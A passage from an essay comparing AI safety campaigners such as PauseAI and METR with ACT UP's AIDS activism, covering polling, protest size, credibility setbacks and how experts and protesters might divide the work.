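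McCoy and Sherman can point to more recent polls. By late September, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A campaigner who wants those standards now has to organise people who mostly agree, which takes less technical knowledge than convincing them, though these people may still care more about their electricity bills when they vote.

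AI safety protests have been small so far. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, compared with more than a thousand at the FDA in 1988. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. In ACT UP, many of the people who best understood the drugs were also willing to risk arrest, because they or their friends needed treatment.

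A movement can also lose credibility for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

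These campaigners cite the climate movement, Gandhi's fasts and the British campaign against the slave trade as models. Nobody in either of Transformer's accounts mentions ACT UP, although it is a closer match for the campaigners' argument because it both held mass protests and sent members to argue with statisticians.

### Dividing the work

ACT UP managed this by dividing the work. A few members of the Treatment and Data Committee learned the science, while several hundred others made posters, joined protests and got arrested. AI safety advocates could do the same, and to some extent already do, since METR studies the models and PauseAI holds protests. Some members of Congress want a similar arrangement. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me".

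The division between experts and other members caused problems in ACT UP. The experts met officials whom other members could not reach, and many of those members came to distrust the experts. When the founders of the Treatment Action Group left in 1992, they took much of the committee's knowledge with them. When experts in New York and San Francisco disagreed over saquinavir in 1994, people who had never learned the science had no good way to choose between them. Ordinary supporters of AI regulation faced a similar problem with SB 1047, which had famous researchers on both sides.

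AI safety's experts and protesters have worked in separate organisations from the start. This avoids some of the resentment that built up within ACT UP, but it also means the experts don't have to answer regularly to the protesters. ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee had to explain itself every Monday to the people it was asking to risk arrest. METR has no such audience, so protesters may never read even its excellent reports, and PauseAI can adopt demands that no evaluator has checked. A short handbook like the one ACT UP wrote for the FDA demonstration would help with both problems, provided the experts had to defend it to the people who would use it.

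Technical details often determine how much risk people end up accepting, so it is hard for the public to decide on an acceptable level of risk and leave the details to specialists. A threshold of $100 million, for example, determines which companies have to take precautions and which models go unchecked. In the AIDS trials, a rule about liver enzymes also seemed technical, but it excluded many people with haemophilia.
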